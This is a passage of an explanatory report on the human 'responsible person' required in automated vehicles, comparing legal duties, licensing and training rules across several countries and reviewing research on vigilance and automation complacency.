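# The "responsible person" in an automated vehicle: attention, skill loss, liability and training

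## What a "responsible person" is asked to do

An automated vehicle can steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver on at least some roads and in some conditions. Several laws and bills still require a human on board who can take over or stop the vehicle when something goes wrong. Statutes and technical standards use various titles for this person, including user-in-charge, safety operator, fallback-ready user and simply driver. "Responsible person" here covers them all. The role often requires little more than an ordinary driving licence. For example, a bill that advanced in the Iowa House in February 2026 would require self-driving commercial vehicles to carry a licensed driver, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle* (2026).

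Suppose a driver meets that requirement. She holds a valid licence, sits in the right seat, and is awake and sober. Her car has driven her to work for eight months, and in that time she has used the pedals only to park. One morning, while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a man walks out from between two parked vans. The software has classified him as part of the background, so the car neither slows down nor sounds a warning. The fact that she meets the requirement does not establish whether she was looking at the road, or whether the law required her to.

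A real crash in China's Jiangxi Province in October 2025 began with a similar error. A Changan car hit a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, killing a family of three, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The car's system had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That driver was using driver assistance and so had to supervise the car throughout, while the woman in the first example may not have had to.

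### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. Six levels, from 0 to 5, divide this task between human and machine. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for the responsible person.

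Level 2 is driver assistance, however capable the car may feel. The system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road at all times and corrects the system's mistakes. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the vehicle has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task in the conditions their makers designed them for. A human must still be ready to resume driving. A Level 4 system also works only in set conditions, but it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, so the person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger while it drives. The short descriptions in the newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) distinguish the levels by what the human must do: continual supervision at Level 2, driving after an alert or an evident malfunction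 at Level 3, and no driving needed to mitigate risk at Level 4.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can drive, which may include the type of road, speed, weather, time of day and traffic density. A Level 3 traffic-jam system, for instance, may drive only on motorways in dense traffic, so a human has to drive before the jam and after it clears. A level therefore applies to whichever system is driving at the moment, and the same person can be a supervisor, a standby and a passenger within one journey. Levels also describe what designers expect people to do, even if people behave differently. According to SAE International, someone who stops watching the road while using driver assistance is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

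When a Level 3 system reaches the limits of the conditions it is designed for or detects a fault, it issues a transition demand, a timed request that the person resume driving, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation paper from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the two bodies that review British law, describes the demand as an alert through sight, sound and touch. The person then has a transition period to work out what is happening on the road and take the controls. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert.

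If nobody takes over, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safer state, usually a controlled stop. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a stable, stopped condition by itself, and on a motorway it may leave the moving lanes first. A Level 3 system may pull onto a clear hard shoulder where there is one, but elsewhere it may only brake to a halt in its lane. Stopping in a motorway lane is better than continuing with nobody in control, but other drivers still have to avoid the stationary car.

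Every step in this sequence depends on the system detecting a problem. A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect, as with the man between the vans. The system therefore issues no transition demand and begins no minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Three duties behind one phrase

A rule that a person on board "must intervene in an emergency" can describe three different jobs.

A person with a monitoring duty must watch the road and the system continuously and intervene without being prompted. Every user of driver assistance has this duty, as do the safety drivers in London's new robotaxis. Since 3 September 2026, Uber passengers there have been able to book cars that run on software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed human behind the wheel ready to intervene (Anthony Gold Solicitors, *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?*, 2026).

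Under a takeover-on-request duty, the person has to resume driving only when the vehicle issues a transition demand, and may look away from the road between demands. SAE International calls the necessary state of mind "receptivity" and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission pointed out that an outsider cannot see receptivity, only behaviour that rules it out, such as wearing noise-cancelling headphones. They also noted that organisations with fire alarms hold fire drills, because people may need to rehearse the response.

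Some legislators have defined this duty carefully. A 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature would require an automated vehicle with a human driver to issue a request after a system failure and, if the driver does not respond in a reasonable time, to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. British law goes further by requiring that a self-driving vehicle be able to travel safely and legally while no one monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention", as quoted in Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

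An attendance duty is a duty to be on board for tasks other than driving, such as helping a passenger who falls ill or talking to the police after a collision. A person who has only this duty does not need to know how to drive, but the duty is more often combined with another duty. Under the explanatory notes to Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge, who may have to take over driving, must also check that the vehicle is insured, that its load is secure and that children are wearing seat belts. They also require the user-in-charge to stay awake and in the driving seat.

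The duties differ sharply in the case of the missed pedestrian. A woman with a takeover-on-request duty could lawfully be reading a report, waiting for a request that never comes. A woman with an attendance duty could call an ambulance afterwards. Only a monitoring duty gives the man any chance of help from inside the car, and the chance is small. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. If he comes into view 40 metres ahead, and hard braking on a dry road takes 14 metres (at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared), the driver has 26 metres, or a little under two seconds, to see him, realise that the car will not stop, and press the pedal. Only a driver supervising an automated system has to judge whether the car will stop by itself. A system that works well may brake later than she would, so the only sign of failure is that braking has not yet begun, and she loses stopping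 distance while she waits to be sure.

A sensor fault is much easier for the person on board to handle when the system announces it. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar sensor in a Level 3 vehicle fails, and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system registers the fault, issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. Someone who was reading may have time to look up, take in the traffic and steer. A duty to take over on request may be enough here, with no duty to watch the road beforehand, provided that an ordinary driver can respond within those seconds.

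Some failures fall between these two events, and the engineering standard handles them less neatly. SAE International expects the person in a Level 3 vehicle to respond to "evident" vehicle failures even without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the person should feel it and steer for the shoulder, but they aren't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found a gap in the standard, which requires neither the Level 3 system nor the person to watch for faults in parts of the vehicle outside the automated driving system, such as the suspension.

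Events outside the vehicle raise the same difficulty. The British government asked what would happen if a police car pulled in behind an automated vehicle and switched on its blue lights, since the rules for automated lane keeping did not explicitly require rear-facing sensors. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British car industry's trade body, replied that the person in the driving seat should remain responsible for "remaining vigilant to extraordinary external conditions". It argued that in a minor collision the force of the braking would draw the person's attention. That is plausible, because someone looking at a screen would feel a jolt. But they might not notice blue lights in a mirror, and requiring them to stay alert for those lights gives them a duty to monitor. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought it reasonable to expect a response to a clear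 and timely transition demand, but had "strong concerns" about any requirement to notice problems without one.

### Five conditions

A law that puts a responsible person in the vehicle protects people only if that person:

1. notices that something is wrong, or receives the transition demand;
2. acts in time;
3. acts correctly, even after months in which the vehicle did the driving;
4. does not cause new crashes by intervening when there was no need.

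It is fair only if a further condition holds:

5. those who take the blame could have done what the law asked of them.

Noticing, acting in time and acting correctly form a chain, and modest weaknesses in each link add up quickly. If a person notices four dangerous errors in five, reacts in time to four in five of those, and then does the right thing four times in five, he or she prevents about half of the crashes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Needless intervention then counts against that gain. Over a given distance, and treating all crashes as equally serious:

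net crashes prevented = (e × n × t × a) − (u × c)

Here e is the number of errors that would cause a crash without help, n is the chance that the person notices an error, t is the chance of then acting in time, and a is the chance of then acting correctly. The number of needless interventions is u, and c is the chance that one of them causes a crash. With 10 dangerous errors, the chances above, and 100 needless interventions that each have a one in a hundred chance of causing a crash, the person prevents about five crashes and causes one. If the manufacturer improves the system so that it makes only one dangerous error over the same distance, but the person intervenes needlessly as often as before, the person prevents about half a crash and still causes one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a human safeguard that helps with a poor system may not help with a good one. The chance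 of noticing may also fall. The engineers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, quoted by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, argue that human supervisors become less reliable as failures become rarer.

Fairness needs to be a separate condition because a rule can reduce crashes overall and still treat an individual driver unjustly. For example, a monitoring duty might save many pedestrians but leave a driver facing prosecution for hitting one who stepped out too late for anyone to react. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission observed that a person who must monitor the system, and whose dangerous driving kills someone, might spend years in prison. A British user-in-charge, by contrast, has immunity from the most serious driving offences while an authorised system is driving.

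A duty is "nominal" when it exists on paper but at least one of these conditions fails. The test is whether an ordinary person in the role can perform the duty week after week in the actual vehicle. A monitoring duty is nominal if most attentive, law-abiding people in that seat would have missed the same pedestrian, but not merely because one driver missed a pedestrian while texting. Restating a nominal duty in stronger statutory language does not improve people's eyesight or reaction time.

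### Where the evidence comes from

There is little direct observation of such people. Few private owners have used a Level 3 system, and those who have could use it only in narrow conditions. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is discontinuing its system in the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. British law includes the role of user-in-charge, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle until its Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. That statement is still a draft and needs Parliament's approval, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, in which the trade association techUK describes its response to the consultation.

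Much of the evidence comes from driver assistance, driving simulators and aircraft. Drivers who use assistance systems have a monitoring duty, so their behaviour is direct evidence of whether people can fulfil one. It is weaker evidence of how someone who was lawfully watching a film would respond to a transition demand. Assistance systems also tend to need correction more often than a mature automated driving system would, so their drivers get reminders and practice that a responsible person would lack.

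In a simulator, researchers can have the automation miss the same pedestrian for every participant and time each response precisely. But nobody can get hurt, participants often suspect that something is about to happen, and a session lasts minutes or hours, while the real role would last for months. The measured reaction times are probably faster than a bored commuter's would be, although the absence of real danger may also make some participants careless.

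Airline pilots provide the longest record of skilled people working with automation. Most of the differences between them and motorists favour the pilots. Airlines select, retrain and regularly test them, a colleague usually sits beside them, and at cruising altitude they often have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. Any trouble pilots have with automation is therefore a warning about drivers who have only a licence, and those drivers may struggle even where pilots cope.

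## What the laws require, and what training they ask for

In May 2026, the Colorado legislature passed a bill that gave the person on board an automated truck a demanding job but required no training for it. Under the bill, nobody could use an automated driving system to drive a truck of 26,001 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes) or more on a highway unless someone with a commercial driver's licence was in the cab. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning a requirement that a commercial motor vehicle have a human present* (2026), calls this person only "an individual". The individual had to monitor how the truck performed on the road and intervene where necessary "to avoid illegal or unsafe driving". This duty applies even when the system gives no warning of a failure.

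The seating rule fits this duty badly. The individual had to sit in the driver's seat only if the truck was carrying hazardous materials. With any other load, they could sit in the passenger seat, which usually has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and the bill did not require a second set of controls or a stop button. Someone sitting there could see a stationary car ahead, notice that the truck was not slowing down, and have no way to stop it. A cautious haulier might have put the individual in the driver's seat anyway, because the bill also required them to be "prepared to intervene", but the text left that open to interpretation.

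A commercial licence is a stronger qualification than the car licence that most of the laws below rely on. American applicants take a knowledge test and a driving test in the class of vehicle concerned, and since 2022 most first-time applicants have also had to complete a federal training course. This prepares someone to drive a truck by hand. The Colorado bill added no instruction in how an automated truck behaves, how it fails or how to take over from it. It also had no recency requirement, a rule that a person may act only if they have practised within a stated period. The legislature set aside $14,357 to carry out the bill in its first year, mostly for the computer system that handles licences and vehicle records, and none of it for training.

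The fine was $1,000 for a first conviction and $2,000 for a second, and it doubled after that. Intervention was a condition of using the system lawfully, so on a literal reading, a monitor who missed a dangerous error would have put the truck's operator in breach of the law, however hard the error was to see. The chief of the state patrol would have had to report on the rule's effects on highway safety by November 2030, and the rule would have expired in September 2031.

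As first introduced, the bill would have gone to Colorado's voters in November 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The legislature dropped the referendum and passed the bill by 59 votes to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 28 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). Both majorities were larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the session had already ended. Existing state law therefore still applies. It lets people use an automated driving system, with or without a human on board, if the system can comply with every law that governs the task it is performing.

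Polis had also vetoed the bill's predecessor, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025), which had the same licence, monitoring and seating rules. Lawmakers in Alaska (HB217), New York (S7956), Florida (H1469) and Kentucky (HB223) have similarly proposed requiring a licensed human in automated trucks.

### The argument over a mandatory human

Most supporters of these rules cite safety. Iowa's bill, HF 2375, goes further than Colorado's because it covers driverless taxis as well as trucks. Tamara Marcus, who lobbies for a branch of the Teamsters union, told Iowa Public Radio that driverless vehicles had already been in accidents and that the technology "just isn't there yet". The union represents commercial drivers, whose jobs are also at stake. It therefore has a reason to favour the rule even if a human on board does not prevent crashes, though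 that does not make the safety argument wrong.

The safety case is easiest to make for attendance duties. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that a power cut in San Francisco left driverless Waymo taxis stalled in junctions, and that officials in Austin said a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. A person on board might have moved those cars within a minute or so, without needing fast reactions. In July 2026, the federal road safety agency wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles obstructing police and other emergency workers (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026).

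California has tried to solve this problem without putting anyone in the vehicle. New rules from its Department of Motor Vehicles require companies to be able to clear their vehicles from an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. A state law signed on 30 September 2026, SB 1246, adds "local incident technicians" who attend in person, and sets rules on where remote drivers are based and what licences they hold. Most of that law takes effect in July 2028. Labour organisations and emergency workers supported it, which suggests that some of the groups behind human-on-board rules will accept alternatives. However, two minutes may be a long time for an ambulance crew, and a technician still has to travel to the vehicle.

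Opponents also cite safety. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis said Colorado's bill would have had the opposite of its intended effect by keeping out technology that could make the roads safer. Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* adds that he pointed to human error. The bill would have added a human monitor to a truck that was already driving itself, so human error counts against the bill only if the requirement kept automated trucks off the road, or if monitors caused crashes by intervening needlessly. Polis was relying on the first possibility.

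The fear is plausible, because much of the saving from an automated truck comes from removing the driver. The clearest figures come from Russia, where automated trucks had driven more than 20 million km by the end of August 2026. On routes longer than 700 km they cut costs by 15 to 20%, according to 110km.ru's *Когда по дорогам России поедут машины без водителя* (2026), but that saving depends on the driver leaving the cab. An automated truck covers the 1,600 km from St Petersburg to Kazan in 24 hours, while a truck with a driver takes about 58 because the driver has to rest. These figures come from a government and an industry that want the technology to succeed, and American costs will differ. Even so, they help explain why a company might see a requirement to keep a person in the cab as close to a ban.

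The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA, 2026), a trade group, similarly wrote to a Colorado Senate committee that the bill would impede companies from bringing the benefits of automated vehicles to the state. Its letter called the person a "human observer", but the bill required more than observation. This difference matters because an observer who cannot or does not intervene adds cost without preventing anything. Polis also objected that the state would lose its place on "the cutting edge of innovation" (Axios, *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry*, 2026).

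Another objection is that regulation belongs to the federal government. Michael Triplett of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued this in Iowa, and added that the state bill would restrict driverless transport run by airports. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy that envisages federal rules on automated driving systems, including performance standards, but the strategy creates no binding obligations. Until federal rules are in place, states still have to decide whether a truck may drive with nobody on board.

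Neither side in these exchanges has said much about training. Supporters treat the commercial licence as proof that the person can do the job, while opponents do not want the person there at all. Colorado's bill contained no proposal based on the view that a human could help, but only with suitable preparation.

### Britain's user-in-charge

British law requires the government to authorise a car before anyone may use it as a self-driving vehicle. The car must be able to travel "autonomously", meaning that its own equipment controls it while nobody monitors it. This rules out Colorado's approach, which requires a human to watch continuously while using the system.

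According to Mondaq, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows for two kinds of vehicle. A "no-user-in-charge" vehicle can drive itself for a whole journey, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. A vehicle with a user-in-charge may need that person to drive for part of the journey.

Users-in-charge may have to drive at any point, so they need a licence for the vehicle and must be fit to drive. Fitness covers health, eyesight and sobriety, so they may not be drunk even while the car is driving itself. Users-in-charge can meet this standard without having driven recently, practised responding to a transition demand, or learned what the car does if nobody responds, and the Act requires no training in any of this.

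Detailed rules could still fill the gap, since much of the Act is not yet in force. In December 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on several parts of it, which closed on 5 March 2026. It then consulted until 9 September on the Statement of Safety Principles, which will set the standard for authorised vehicles. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government proposed ten principles. They all concern the vehicle, which should, for example, detect hazards and respond to them proactively, interact safely with the emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits it was designed for. techUK expects the government to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year, and any training rule for users-in-charge would probably have to come from that stage.

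Under the draft standard, the vehicle should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which techUK calls a materially higher bar than the average driver. In British law, a person who drives below the standard of a competent and careful driver already commits the offence of careless driving. The government must test the vehicle against its standard before authorising it and assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, but the person who takes over from the vehicle passed a driving test once, perhaps decades ago.

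Automated cars on British roads are trial vehicles operating under ordinary driving law until the government authorises them. Anthony Gold Solicitors describe the person behind the wheel of a London robotaxi as a trained safety driver. The company running the service trains that driver, but a private owner would not necessarily receive any training under the new Act.

### Drivers who may look away

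Germany has had rules for a person in this position since 2017, longer than almost any other country. Section 1b of its Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system drives, but the driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* ("ready to perceive") to the extent needed to take over. The driver must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when he or she recognises, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

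This second occasion makes the German duty slightly wider than a duty to take over only on request. If heavy snow starts to cover the road and the car keeps going, the driver can't simply wait for an alert. Much depends on what counts as obvious to someone who is lawfully reading, and the section doesn't list permitted activities or set a minimum time for looking up. A burst tyre would be obvious to someone looking at a page, but a pedestrian whom the system has mistaken for background probably would not. The driver needs only the ordinary licence for the vehicle.

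In 2021 Germany added a separate role, the "technical supervisor", for vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel. The supervisor works from outside the vehicle and can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a parked lorry. The implementing ordinance, as adopted in 2022, requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering. Manufacturers must also offer training to the people involved in operating these vehicles. German law requires no extra preparation for someone who may have to take the wheel at motorway speed, even though it requires a technical education for a supervisor who mainly helps vehicles that are waiting for a response.

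Japan's Road Traffic Act has a similar pair of roles. Since April 2020 it has allowed the driver of a Level 3 car to use a phone or watch a screen while the system drives, provided that they can resume driving at once. The driver needs only an ordinary licence. Since April 2023 the Act has allowed Level 4 services with no driver, if the operator has a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The operator has to appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or watch it remotely.

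A Japanese supervisor on board the vehicle comes closer than anyone else in these laws to having only an attendance duty. The supervisor deals with police instructions and the aftermath of a crash, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself. Because the supervisor is not the driver, the Act does not require a driving licence for the role, but it does require the operator to teach its staff their legal duties. These requirements suit the job, and they show that a legislature can require training for someone inside the vehicle when it defines the job as something other than driving.

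The Czech Republic is one of two central European countries that have more recently followed the German model. Czech drivers need not watch the road while an approved Level 3 system is active, but they must remain fit to drive and respond to its requests, according to Metro.cz's *Česko otevřelo dveře autonomním vozům. Jaká budou pravidla a pojistné události?*, which draws on a press release quoting an insurer. They may not hold a phone to make a call, even while the car is driving itself. Japan allows handheld calls, so the two legislatures disagree about how distracted a driver can be and still take over. The insurer expects it to be several years before Level 3 cars arrive in significant numbers.

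Slovakia's new law applies from 1 December 2026. In Refresher's *Taxík bez šoféra už čoskoro aj na slovenských cestách*, the transport analyst Jozef Drahovský says that a person at the wheel of a car with a self-driving function may do other things, but must take over safely when the system issues a takeover request, "or in a critical situation even without" one. If Drahovský's summary is accurate, the Slovak duty is stricter than the German one, because a situation can be critical without being obvious to someone who was allowed to look away.

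Slovakia requires fully driverless cars to have a human supervisor in a control centre in the country. The supervisor must be over 18, have at least three years' driving experience and complete training from the manufacturer. A supervisor may watch several cars at once but drive only one. Refresher reports no comparable experience or training rule for the person at the wheel. No vehicle has yet received a permit.

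### Russia and China

Russia's government sent its parliament a bill on highly automated vehicles on 13 November 2026. It covers Levels 3 to 5 and would replace the temporary regimes under which companies have tested these vehicles since 2018, usually with an operator in the cab to back up the software. The bill has gone to a committee of the State Duma, the lower house, which can still change it. It is planned to take effect on 1 September 2027.

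At Level 3 the driver would have to take control when the system signals, according to Vedomosti's *В Госдуму внесли законопроект о правилах эксплуатации беспилотных автомобилей* (2026). 110km.ru's *Кто ответит за ДТП с беспилотником* (2026) reports that the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not react. Level 4 and 5 vehicles would not need anyone on board, but they would have to be connected to a remote support service, whose operator helps when a Level 4 system cannot handle a situation.

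The bill's training provisions concern these remote operators. Kommersant's *Беспилотники просятся на дороги* reports that, under amendments to Russia's education law, the Transport Ministry would write model vocational programmes for them, with theory, simulator sessions and practical work. This is among the most specific training requirements in the laws and bills compared here. The published accounts of the bill mention no equivalent for the Level 3 driver, who would have much less time to respond than an operator helping a vehicle that can stop safely by itself.

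China has so far dealt mainly with who counts as the driver and who pays. In February 2026 its Supreme People's Court ruled that switching on driver assistance does not make the software the driver. Fakti.bg's *Китай реши кой носи отговорност при инцидент с включен автопилот* reports that the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for safety, however advanced the functions. The ruling confirms that everyone who uses such a system must monitor it, but requires no qualification beyond the licence they already hold.

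China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law of August 2026 would make manufacturers pay the fines for traffic violations by their self-driving cars, according to *En Chine, les constructeurs pourraient bientôt devoir payer les infractions* (Baut, 2026). A mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems is due to take effect in July 2027. Fining manufacturers gives them a reason to build cars that obey the law, but it does not by itself prepare the person in a Level 3 car to take over when the system hands back control.

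### Who has to be trained

The table compares the roles as the law or bill stood in late 2026. "Driving licence" means the ordinary licence for the vehicle concerned.

| Who must be present | Where they sit | Duty | Licence or training | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, HB26-1286: individual in an automated heavy truck | Anywhere in the cab; driver's seat with hazardous loads | Monitoring | Commercial licence; no further training | Vetoed 28 May 2026 |
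| Great Britain: user-in-charge | Where they can take the controls | Takeover on request, plus attendance tasks | Driving licence and fitness to drive | Enacted 2024; partly in force; no vehicle authorised |
| Germany: driver | Driver's seat | Takeover on request, or when the need is obvious | Driving licence | In force since 2017 |
| Germany: technical supervisor | Outside the vehicle | Approving manoeuvres and switching the system off | Technical degree or technician's qualification | In force since 2021 |
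| Japan: driver of a Level 3 car | Driver's seat | Takeover on request | Driving licence | In force since 2020 |
| Japan: supervisor of a Level 4 service | On board or at remote equipment | Attendance, or remote watching | Instruction by the operator | In force since 2023 |
| Czech Republic: driver | Driver's seat | Takeover on request | Driving licence | In force; no Level 3 car approved yet |
| Slovakia: driver | Driver's seat | Takeover on request, or unprompted in a critical situation | Driving licence | In force from 1 December 2026 |
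| Slovakia: remote supervisor | Control centre in Slovakia | Watching, and driving if needed | Three years' driving experience and manufacturer's training | In force from 1 December 2026; no permit issued |
| Russia: driver of a Level 3 vehicle | Driver's seat | Takeover on request | Driving licence | Bill in committee, November 2026 |
| Russia: remote support operator | Outside the vehicle | Remote support | Vocational programme with theory, simulator and practice | Bill in committee, November 2026 |

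Eight of these eleven roles can be performed inside the vehicle, and six of those require only an ordinary driving licence. The other two are Colorado's, which would have required a commercial licence, and Japan's, which requires instruction for a supervisor who does not drive. The three roles performed only from outside the vehicle all require a technical qualification or special training. California's 2026 rules fit the same pattern, with new training standards for employees who assist vehicles remotely. The sample is small, and two of the places have only a bill, but the division between people inside and outside the vehicle is consistent.

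The difference in training rules between remote operators and people inside the vehicle probably reflects what is easy to regulate. A remote operator works for a company that needs a permit, so the state can attach a training rule to the permit and inspect the records. The person inside is usually a private motorist who already has a licence. Requiring a course for every buyer of a Level 3 car would mean new instructors and tests, and some buyers would choose a different car. Legislators can also reason that a licence already proves its holder can drive.

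The difficulty of the two jobs explains the division less well. A remote operator cannot feel the road, depends on cameras and a data connection, and may be looking after several vehicles, so training is useful there. But a remote operator will often be dealing with a vehicle that has already slowed down or stopped, while a driver responding to a transition demand may have a few seconds in moving traffic. The monitor in Colorado's bill might have had less time than that and no warning.

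A driving licence shows that its holder could once drive a car by hand to a set standard. The driving test does not assess whether someone can respond to a transition demand, or can recognise that a car which normally brakes late is not going to brake at all. The British, German and Japanese rules for the person at the wheel do not require any recent driving either. In Britain, a person who passes the test at 17 ordinarily keeps the right to drive a car until 70 without taking another. A user-in-charge of 60 could therefore rely on a test passed 43 years earlier when taking over from an automated car, even if the car had done nearly all the driving for the past year.

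## Whether the person will notice: vigilance and automation complacency

A licensed driver can use her skills only after she realises that she needs to take over. The first of the five conditions is therefore that she notices something is wrong or receives the transition demand. Two well-studied effects make noticing less likely. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as the time spent watching increases. It can affect a sailor watching an empty sea, with no machine involved. Automation complacency is poorer checking of an automated system because it has usually worked. It can affect even the first minute of a drive if the previous hundred drives went well.

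Loss of vigilance and automation complacency both differ from fatigue, distraction and overtrust. Fatigue comes from lack of sleep or long effort, whereas a well-rested person can start missing signals within 15 minutes. Distraction is attention to something other than the task. The paid safety operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had been looking away from the road. Overtrust is a mistaken belief. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) defines it as expecting more of a system than it can do. A driver can be complacent without overtrust. She may know from the manual that her car does not recognise temporary barriers, and still look out for them less often in her eighth month with the car than in her first.

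These differences matter to legislators because each problem needs a different remedy. Limits on driving hours address fatigue, and a phone ban addresses distraction. Neither would do much for a driver who is rested and not using a phone but has watched her car drive well for half an hour.

### From submarines to cockpits

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on workload. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

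In Mackworth's Clock Test (1948), participants watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. They also took longer to respond. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it came in the first 15, so an ordinary commute is long enough for most of the decline to occur.

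People are worse at noticing a signal when it is brief or faint, when they cannot predict when or where it will appear, or when many harmless events occur around it at irregular intervals. A man stepping out between parked vans on a busy street closely fits this description.

Some of the laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In a series of experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady. An experienced driver may well recognise a pedestrian automatically, but someone supervising an automated car also has to recognise that the car is not going to brake, and may never have seen it fail to do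 so.

Mackworth's participants had no automated system to rely on, but those in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did. They carried out simulated flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the automation's failures. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting failures. They probably checked the automation less than the other group did because its reliability didn't change.

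In the same research, participants who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends on how people divide limited attention between tasks. A law that forbids supervising drivers to do anything but monitor therefore addresses the right problem, provided that drivers obey it and can stay attentive for longer than an experimental session.

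In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or wait for its prompt, instead of checking other evidence. A statutory duty to pay attention is also an instruction, though one backed by a penalty, and laboratory studies provide little evidence of what the threat of prosecution adds. But the radar observers had a stronger motive than most motorists and still missed submarines.

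### Why a more reliable system gets less checking

Suppose a system misses a dangerous object once in every 1,000 hours of driving on average, and a commuter uses it for 250 hours a year. If the failures are random, the chance that she experiences none in the first year is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. Most owners would therefore check the system all year without catching a failure, just as they would if it never failed.

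Psychologists often analyse vigilance with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from its background. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before acting. If correct decisions carry no cost, the best policy is to intervene when:

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here L is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is failing than if it is working, and p is the probability, before considering that evidence, that a worrying moment is a real failure. F measures how bad a needless intervention is, and M measures how bad it is to miss a failure.

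Suppose a driver thinks that missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. If one worrying moment in 100 is a real failure, she should brake when what she sees is at least about 0.1 times as likely during a failure as during normal operation. She should therefore brake even when the evidence mildly suggests that the system is working. If the manufacturer improves the car until only one such moment in 100,000 is a real failure, this threshold rises to about 100. She should then wait for strong evidence of a failure, which leaves her less distance to stop.

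The numbers are invented, and drivers don't do this calculation, but people in experiments behave somewhat as if they did. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the vigilance decrement often reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, with no loss of sensitivity, perhaps because participants learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals are hard to tell from the background. This complicates blame, because a driver who waits to be sure may be responding sensibly to how the car has behaved so far.

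### Watching the road while the car drives

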